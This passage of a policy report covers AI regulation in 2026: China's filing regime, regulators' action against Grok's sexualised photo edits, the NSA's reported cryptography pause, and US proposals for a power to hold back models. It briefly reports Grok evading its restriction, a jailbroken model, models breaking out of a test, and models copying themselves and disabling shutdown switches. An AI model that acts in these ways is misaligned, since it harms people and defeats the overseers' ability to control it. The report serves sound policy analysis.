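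The standard probably explains this. It requires developers to have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment in-house after "important" updates, and assessors check that they keep records of doing so. Officials appear to review a service when it launches and then leave most later versions to the developer. Apple Intelligence did return to officials, but for new devices. It completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

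Registering services avoids having to decide when an update becomes a new model, because officials approve a service and the developer can change the network behind it. But officials may then know little about the network people are using. If a Chinese model became much better at hacking without changing its name, as Mythos Preview did in the spring, the improvement might be recorded only in the developer's own files, and only if its in-house test measured hacking.

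CSET also doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry.

### Weights, business use and internal use

The Measures apply to services for the domestic public. When they came out, the law firm Han Kun (2023) noted that they exclude research and internal applications. They also exclude business and industrial uses that don't serve the public. A developer can therefore use an unreleased model to write code or design the next one without filing, as it probably could under the European rules.

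The registration requirement also mostly doesn't cover published weights. Moonshot AI's chatbot is a service for the Chinese public, but uploading the files of Kimi K3 for anyone to download probably isn't. A company that used those files to run a public chatbot in China would need to register it, but someone who ran them privately or offered them only to customers abroad would not.

The standard includes rules for models that run on a user's own device. The manufacturer must activate the service through an official channel, push security updates and include a keyword filter that keeps logs. The CAC cleared ten phone-based services between July and October. These rules can work when a manufacturer controls the phone's software, but not for weights that people download and run themselves.

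Many products also reach the public without appearing on either list. In July the CAC reported that a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm digest 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Most of those products cannot have been on the two lists, which together held fewer than 1,900 entries even at the end of August, though some may not have needed to file. The state evidently relies on removing products after launch as well as reviewing them beforehand.

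### New laws and standards

China has no general AI law. It has regulated AI through narrower rules, the latest of which took effect in July 2026 and cover chatbots that imitate human companions. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI law that balances development and security. In November it repeated this and promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

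Standards covering the whole life cycle could apply to training and internal testing, which the 2023 Measures leave out. That will depend on their wording and on whether the drafters add dangerous capabilities to the existing list of forbidden content.

A separate plan to set mandatory security requirements for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions, is further along. The national standards body approved work on it in late July. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese industrial security centre, calls it the first standard of its kind in the world. A test for agents would have to cover their actions as well as their words, so it might better address the worries about hacking.

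### Can other countries copy the speed?

The Chinese record can be read as evidence that an AI industry can develop fast even when the government reviews services one by one before launch. Filings rose sharply in the year that Chinese developers released some of the best open-weight models in the world. More than 700 million people in China use generative AI, according to ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026).

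Much of the speed comes from choices unrelated to politics. Applications built on a filed model skip the full assessment, developers retest their own updates, and business users are exempt. Another government could copy these choices, but it would have to accept the gaps they create, which are more serious when the danger is a cyberattack than when it is an offensive answer.

The other reading is that China can review so many services because its reviews address an easier question, which also serves the state's control over speech. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the group Human Rights in China (HRIC), argues that political requirements are increasingly part of the design and operation of AI systems. The standard supports this, since its list of risks begins with subversion of state power. The James Madison Institute fears that US review could become a political tool, and the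 Chinese rules openly make review one.

The test covers privacy, discrimination and intellectual property as well as the political list. All of these subjects take little work to check. A reviewer can read 1,000 answers against a list, tolerate some failures and rely on a keyword filter to catch others. Testing whether a model can break into a network takes specialists and a simulated target, and people can still dispute the result. The gap between CAISI's two or so evaluations a month and the CAC's 50 filings is therefore weak evidence of which body is more efficient.

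The second reading explains more of the speed. But a government concerned about hacking or biology would not need to test 50 services a month for those risks. It could use the filings to pick out the few strongest models and send only those to specialists. The CAC already has the legal basis to do this, since developers must give it a working service with the filters off before launch. However, a Chinese developer could publish a model's weights without first offering it as a service in China, and the CAC might then have no filing to examine.

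## Restricting one capability: Grok's image editing and AI cryptography research

China reviews whole services, and US officials held back whole models in June and July 2026. In two other cases that year, governments tried to stop one harmful ability and leave the rest of the model alone. In January, regulators on three continents acted against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to undress strangers in photographs. Later in the year, according to news reports, the NSA asked leading developers to stop using AI for research on breaking codes.

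### The images made with Grok

In late December 2025, X, the social network owned by xAI, made it easy to alter a posted picture by asking Grok. Users soon asked for pictures of real women, and sometimes children, wearing bikinis or even less. The altered pictures appeared publicly, often in replies to the person in the photograph.

Because the images were public, outsiders could estimate how many were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Some of the pictures showed consenting or invented people, so neither figure is a count of victims, but both indicate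 abuse on a very large scale.

Regulators moved within weeks, and each relied on a law that already existed.

| Authority | Law | Main step | Days after 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | A 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services | Blocked Grok on 10 January | 12 |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Blocked Grok on 11 January | 13 |
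| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | 14 |
| California's attorney general | State laws on deepfake pornography, child abuse images and unfair competition | Ordered xAI to stop on 16 January | 18 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January | 28 |

Some of them had acted earlier in smaller ways. Malaysia sent X notices on 3 and 8 January, then blocked Grok after judging that the company's replies relied too heavily on users to report abuse. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 8 January, the Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, because its powers over models under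 the AI Act did not begin until August.

Only Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access themselves. They blocked all of Grok, so someone in Jakarta who used it to translate letters lost access along with the people making abusive pictures. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised better controls.

Italy's data protection authority set the precedent for this kind of measure in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for four weeks. Its 2025 order against DeepSeek also applied to a whole service.

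### What xAI changed, and what testers found

xAI was the only party that could remove the function and leave the rest of Grok running. Its first attempt, on 9 January, limited image requests to the Grok account on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of pictures but kept the function for anyone who paid, and the separate Grok app remained open to others.

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying ones. It also promised to block such images of real people in places where they are illegal. The announcement came 16 days after the start of the period the campaign group measured. Ofcom had opened its investigation two days earlier and California's attorney general announced one the same day, but neither had yet ordered xAI to change anything. The threat of legal action, the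 blocks and bad publicity apparently led X to act before the formal procedures could force it to.

Grok could still make sexualised images of real people after the restriction. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other wearing clothes and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests. However, Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images, so the restriction had worked best where the results were public.

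The other companies' image tools refused these requests and were still useful, so xAI's failure to do the same was at least partly a matter of effort or choice.

Existing law also had gaps. Ofcom could investigate the sharing of images on X, but it concluded in February that the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

### The request to stop code-breaking research

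Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret. Researchers test it by trying to break it, and AI models are now good enough at mathematics to help. On 3 December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team in close contact with it, and that the request was already some weeks old.

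Reuters then reported, citing sources, that Google's AI cryptography research had also nearly stopped in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

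These accounts come from unnamed people and leave much unclear. VandeHei (2026) also reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every company agreed. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

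OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they justified the research as a way to give defenders time, and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) interprets this as pushback against limits on American companies.

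Altman was more accommodating a day later. He said on a podcast that encryption was something of a special case because the government had a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results.

As reported, the NSA's request was selective, unlike the summer's measures. It left the models running and asked companies' own researchers to avoid one subject, whereas Lutnick's order had shut everyone out of two models for every purpose. The request was also a rare attempt to restrict a developer's internal use of its models, which the European and Chinese rules mostly don't cover.

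The agency is considering further restrictions and, according to Geo News, has shared three proposals with companies: US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look for the NSA at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. A clearance rule would cause some of the same problems as the June order, because the companies employ many foreign experts. One source warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

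There may be more such cases. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or explain what power officials used. If the claim is right, it is hard to reconcile with the White House's insistence in July that developers need no permission to release a model.

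### Would a pause help?

One argument for a pause is that China might steal the companies' research and use it to make progress of its own, which VandeHei reports intelligence officials feared. A pause also gives banks, governments and software makers more time to adopt the newer standards. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years to adopt them and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

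Another reason for caution, which doesn't apply to ordinary software flaws, is that no later update can protect an encrypted message someone has already stored. That person can read it whenever a method of breaking the encryption is found. Castro (2026) notes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the NSA warns adversaries are already collecting encrypted information.

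Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that some results need to be kept secret, but not that research should slow down. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that people can trust an encryption method only if it has survived serious attempts to break it. In her view, researchers who find something that threatens a system in use should disclose it carefully and allow time for repairs. But stopping them from looking leaves the system just as weak, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is standard in the field.

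The joint statement supports her last point. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, which suggests that a third with comparable models could do the same. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point to Reuters, saying that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

Castro, who writes for a technology policy think tank, adds the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held the keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious vulnerability in the device, and the government eventually dropped the plan after strong opposition. If officials control research into security weaknesses, they also control research that could reveal flaws in the government's own systems.

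The timing may also favour openness. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is already choosing and adopting new cryptographic methods. A flaw is far easier to fix if researchers find it before a method is widely used.

One of the sources who spoke to Reuters compared the time lost to the pause, nearly two months at Anthropic, with estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is rough because the 90 days refer to general ability. The AI Security Institute measured a longer lag in hacking, and neither figure covers research mathematics. Still, a pause that lasts until everyone has changed their encryption would probably last longer than any of these leads.

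### Reviewing papers before publication

The NSA had a similar quarrel with university researchers almost fifty years earlier. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society, warning that presenting papers on cryptography at a conference might break arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the society went ahead with the conference and the government did nothing. The NSA's director later denied that the agency was responsible for the letter. The government also put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but lifted it after protests.

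The agency sought stronger legal authority by asking Congress for a law limiting publication, but failed to get one, according to The Encryption Compendium. The Justice Department had meanwhile concluded in an internal memorandum that using the arms export rules to stop publication was an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Around 1981, the group recommended a compromise, a voluntary trial in which authors could send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's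 science adviser, but authors and publishers could ignore the result.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through this process. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those were resolved. That was a light burden for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time.

Davida, the group's only dissenter, thought a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, especially as more people entered the field. Two years later, in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) judged that voluntary review had failed and proposed a law to authorise a limited form of review. In 1996 the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* still listed NSA review of conference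 material among the causes of conflict with academics.

The early record is good evidence that officials and researchers can handle a few sensitive papers without a ban. It is weaker evidence that review prevents harm, because 46 papers is a small sample and an author with a dangerous result could decline to take part. Wallerstein himself doubted that this kind of review would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did.

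The NSA still has the expertise, but a developer can now run many copies of a model on mathematical problems day and night, and an important result may exist for months without anyone writing a paper. Review at publication would miss such a result. But only a few companies have such models, so the NSA could ask each of them for early notice of serious findings. This would preserve the useful part of the 1981 arrangement and fit Goldwasser's distinction between careful disclosure and slower research. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have already done something similar.

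### Why the images were easier to single out

A law can describe the harm done with Grok without mentioning AI. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or computer-made, of identifiable people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A regulator can also check compliance without the developer's help, since Reuters was able to test Grok with just a few reporters, some photographs of themselves and access to the product.

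Nobody can check a pause in cryptography research that way. The work happens inside the company and produces ideas, so outsiders would have to take the company's word that it had stopped. An inspector would have to read the logs of researchers and AI agents, and know enough mathematics to recognise code-breaking described as algebra.

The two abilities also differ in how much a developer loses by removing them. Almost nobody has a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a filter can be strict. It may block a few borderline requests, such as a swimwear shop editing a picture of its own model, but that does little damage. Code-breaking, however, is part of how people design good codes. A request to attack a new scheme could come in the same words from its inventor, a customer deciding whether to trust it, or a thief.

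Removing the skill from the network would be harder still. Breaking a code takes number theory, algebra, programming and the ability to follow long arguments, and a model needs the same skills to check a proof or speed up a calculation. A developer could leave cryptography papers out of the training data, but a model good at the underlying mathematics might work out the methods or learn them from a document a user supplied. Removing the mathematics as well would make the model much less useful.

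Hacking raises the same problem. Developers have tried to control who can use a model's hacking skills instead of removing them, as OpenAI did with Astra. This works acceptably for a closed model with a known group of professional users. The developer still has to sort everyone else's requests, and a stricter classifier blocks more harmless ones, as Fable 5's did with routine coding. Cryptography requests would probably be harder to sort, because they can look like pure mathematics until someone sees what the answer is for.

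A government can still narrow the restriction. The joint statement's phrase, "attacks on widely used cryptography", covers much less than "cryptography research". A classifier could look for the names and structures of the systems that banks and browsers use, and allow a student's exercise or a new design. It would miss an attacker who disguised the problem or split it into harmless-looking parts. It would also block the engineers who maintain those systems, unless the developer could verify who they were.

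## Proposals for a legal power to hold back a model

No US statute expressly lets an official hold back an AI model because it is dangerous. In 2026 US officials used an export law and informal requests instead, while the European Commission gained such a power under the AI Act. Two bills in Congress would create a similar power in the US. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress have also proposed one, but they leave more of the details open.

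### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model if its development, deployment or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model has to give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

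The word "imminent" is less restrictive than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A Secretary could argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster might be years away.

The bill also leaves unclear whether Anthropic could use its main defence from June, that weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot would not count. Anthropic could reply that the bill covers only weapons help that is "not publicly available", and that a rival's chatbot makes the help available. A court would have to choose between the two readings.

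The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

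A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that it is adequate. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The June order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any court reviewed the evidence. One provisional and one final order could together keep a model off the market for 135 days, longer than most leading models have recently stayed ahead.

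The bill suits narrow restrictions because an order can cover particular users, purposes or channels, or apply only while a named safeguard is missing. Such an order could have left Fable 5 mostly available in June. Orders also extend automatically to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the restricted model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer couldn't avoid an order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

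The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on it, so a Secretary who has published no methods could make a finding without an assessment.

The bill covers open-weight models before publication, because its definition of "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify a model. After publication, an order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with it, but not anyone else who already has the files. The computing threshold may matter more than this limit. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A model like Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of training text to reach it. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if better methods made it possible to train dangerous models with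 fewer operations.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day. It would require large AI services to keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to use that ability after a "covered incident" has occurred.

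Covered incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a model hiding an action from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. These last two have no minimum level of harm, so a coding agent that cheats on a customer's task is arguably covered, though the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

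The bill is much narrower on human misuse. A jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 would not be a covered incident, because the danger came from what a user might do and no harm had yet occurred.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* links the proposal to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face. But the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and those models were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out, so it might not cover this incident. The government could argue that Hugging Face's systems were not part of the test. It would be better for the bill to settle this before an emergency. Semafor also doubts that a shutdown command would always work, since models have tried to copy themselves and to disable such switches.

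An order has no time limit. The company can petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order stays in force while the Secretary considers the petition. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails automatically. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would cover a big company hosting an open-weight model but not someone running a downloaded copy.

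The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, is equally new. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both houses, and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. That legislation would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

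### Proposals from Anthropic and others

Anthropic supported a legal power to block models even on the day it lost Fable 5. In a blog post quoted by S&P Global, the company called for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, had compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, but only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes those dangers worse.

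The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers several versions of a power to hold back a model. In the most cautious one, an agency could act only if a developer had skipped its required reports or used an unsuitable evaluator, the evaluator had lacked time or access, or an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger alone. It might also have to sue and let a court impose the remedy.

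This version protects companies well but could be slow. An agency that had to wait for a formal assessment could not have acted in June on Amazon's report or the NSA's opinion. Anthropic allows for temporary measures in urgent cases, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them.

OpenAI proposed a weaker power in its June blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint's evaluator could not block a deployment, according to Khan's (2026) commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology.

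In November Amodei went further and proposed that the government be able to stop a model during training. He had considered limiting the computing power used for AI research, but Johnson reports that he prefers pauses when a model's abilities get ahead of its safeguards, because a developer can end a pause by making the model safer. Amodei suggested that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause was warranted. Parekh describes the proposal as close to a licence to train, because the agency could act even when no danger was imminent.

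On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes and disclosed that the company had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that their essay proposed no role for government.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the executive branch a temporary power to hold back a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These checks would apply whatever legal authority officials used, and would cover open-weight models. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) complicates an override, because the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a vote of one house. Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. It could avoid this by making every order expire unless Congress voted to extend it.

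| Design | Trigger | Who decides | How long | Appeal | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Hearing, then federal court | Covered before publication, above the size threshold |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | No limit stated | Petition to the Secretary, or appeals court | Only through large hosted services |
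| Center for American Progress | Left to Congress | Executive branch | Temporary | Courts, and possibly Congress | Covered |
| Anthropic, June | A breach of testing duties or an adverse risk finding | An agency, or a court at its request | Until the developer corrects the problem | Fast court review | No exemption for large developers |
| Amodei, November | Abilities ahead of safeguards | A qualified agency | Until safeguards catch up | A defined administrative process | A training pause would come before publication |

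AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a different trigger, a ceiling on the total risk a company creates, as measured by outside assessors. One example is 1% existential risk per month. That compounds to more than 11% a year, which few voters would accept if a law stated it openly. The project considers its scheme hard to carry out well, and there is no agreed way to measure such a risk to the nearest percentage point.

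### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar plans, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this a first among the states.

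None of the three laws appears to let a state official stop a release. SB 53 comes closest, though indirectly, because it requires a developer to follow the plan it publishes. If the plan rules out releasing a model with certain abilities, releasing one anyway can bring a fine of up to $1 million. But the developer writes the plan, and $1 million is a small sum for a frontier developer. The three laws mainly produce information, which a federal agency with the power to block releases could use.

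California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to hold back a model. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 similarly banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

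The FRONTIER Act would end much of this experimentation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who worked with Obernolte on an earlier draft, names all three state laws as targets of a clause that blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Amodei takes the opposite view, writing that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A single national rule is simpler for developers, but under the Act, states could not require their own audits if the Commerce Secretary chose not to act.

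### Authority from Congress

A president cannot create a power over private companies just because one seems necessary. In *Youngstown* (1952) the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. Deciding which frontier models the public may use would probably require such authorisation.

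The June order against Anthropic was open to challenge because it relied on export law. Harvard Law Review suggests the company might also have defended itself using an exception for widely distributed software.

Congress also decides what procedures an agency must follow. US agencies normally have to publish proposed regulations for public comment, and courts can set aside arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of its functions from both requirements, which makes it quick to use and hard to challenge. The FRONTIER Act would instead put its regulations through public comment and let a court overturn a final order that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion".

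That test is fairly lenient for the government. Judges would ask whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given sensible reasons. They would rarely replace a technical judgement with their own, so a Secretary who carefully wrote down the reasons for a decision would usually win.

### Prior restraint and model weights

The First Amendment sets a stricter limit if publishing a model counts as speech. Courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, because the public never sees what was withheld. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

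*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) acknowledges that it is unsettled whether weights are speech. The best argument that they are is their similarity to source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and researchers share weights for similar reasons. But nobody can read ideas in a list of billions of numbers the way people can in source code, so weights look more like a working machine.

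Courts may be able to treat a model's code as speech and still allow some regulation of it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated code as speech but let the government regulate what the code does when someone runs it. That reasoning could support an order aimed at a model's ability to attack networks, but it would not support one aimed at the opinions the model expresses.

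The legal risk also depends on how a developer releases the model. Suspending a closed model restricts a commercial service, though its users could claim a right to receive its answers. Stopping a researcher from posting weights looks much more like stopping publication, so the government's case is weakest for open-weight models. These are also the models for which it most needs to act before release, because it can't recall the files once they are posted.

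Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even while it is unsettled whether the First Amendment covers weights. The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must go to court and prove its case, and any restraint before the ruling must be brief. The FRONTIER Act meets these requirements poorly, because a provisional order can last 45 days without ordinary court review and the developer has to file the lawsuit. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue fits them much better. Congress could use that procedure for open weights and keep the FRONTIER Act's faster procedure for closed services.

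### Politics, large companies and expertise

The most serious objection to a blocking power is that a president could abuse it. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while his family has money invested in a competitor that is releasing its own. It also points to the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which began months before the export order. Even a justified order against a company already in a dispute with the administration would look like retaliation.

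The FRONTIER Act leaves this danger partly in place. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, makes the final decision and appoints the official who advises on it. The bill requires written reasons and prompt reports to Congress, but it makes only final orders public. The government could therefore hold back a developer's best model for six weeks without publishing an explanation.

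Refusing to pass a law would not remove the danger, because officials can already restrict models informally. A clause in the bill would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside that procedure, the clause would ban both orders and informal pressure whose purpose or effect was to limit a model on that ground. This is probably the bill's most valuable protection, but it depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter in June cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could do the same and argue that the clause did not apply.

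Anthropic also suggests requiring an agency to treat models with equivalent abilities alike. This rule would have helped in June, when nobody outside government could tell whether officials had tested competing models. It would make retaliation easier to prove, since a developer could point to a similar model still on sale.

Critics also suspect large companies of wanting regulation that smaller competitors can't afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's plan would revive the accusation that the company seeks strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by basing its requirements on revenue and spending. Annual audits apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Continuous outside assessment applies only to those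 with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Large companies could also influence the system through their assessors. Each of the biggest developers would choose and hire its own, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the industry and lets officials revoke their licences if the models they approve prove inadequately protected. Anthropic's framework proposes rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Random assignment seems the stronger remedy, because assessors gain little by pleasing a developer that can't choose them.

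Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Outside assessors would help, and the FRONTIER Act would require them to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary would still have to judge disputed evidence under pressure, as officials did with Fable 5. Without a well-funded testing body, a blocking power would give officials more authority but no better information for using it.

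### Liability and rules on use

Some people would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause than give governments the power to hold back models. The law professor Gabriel Weil set out a detailed version of this proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under this approach, officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous, and safe models aren't delayed. Developers are liable for every revision, so no one has to decide whether it counts as a new model. Developers, who know most about their products, decide how much care to take.

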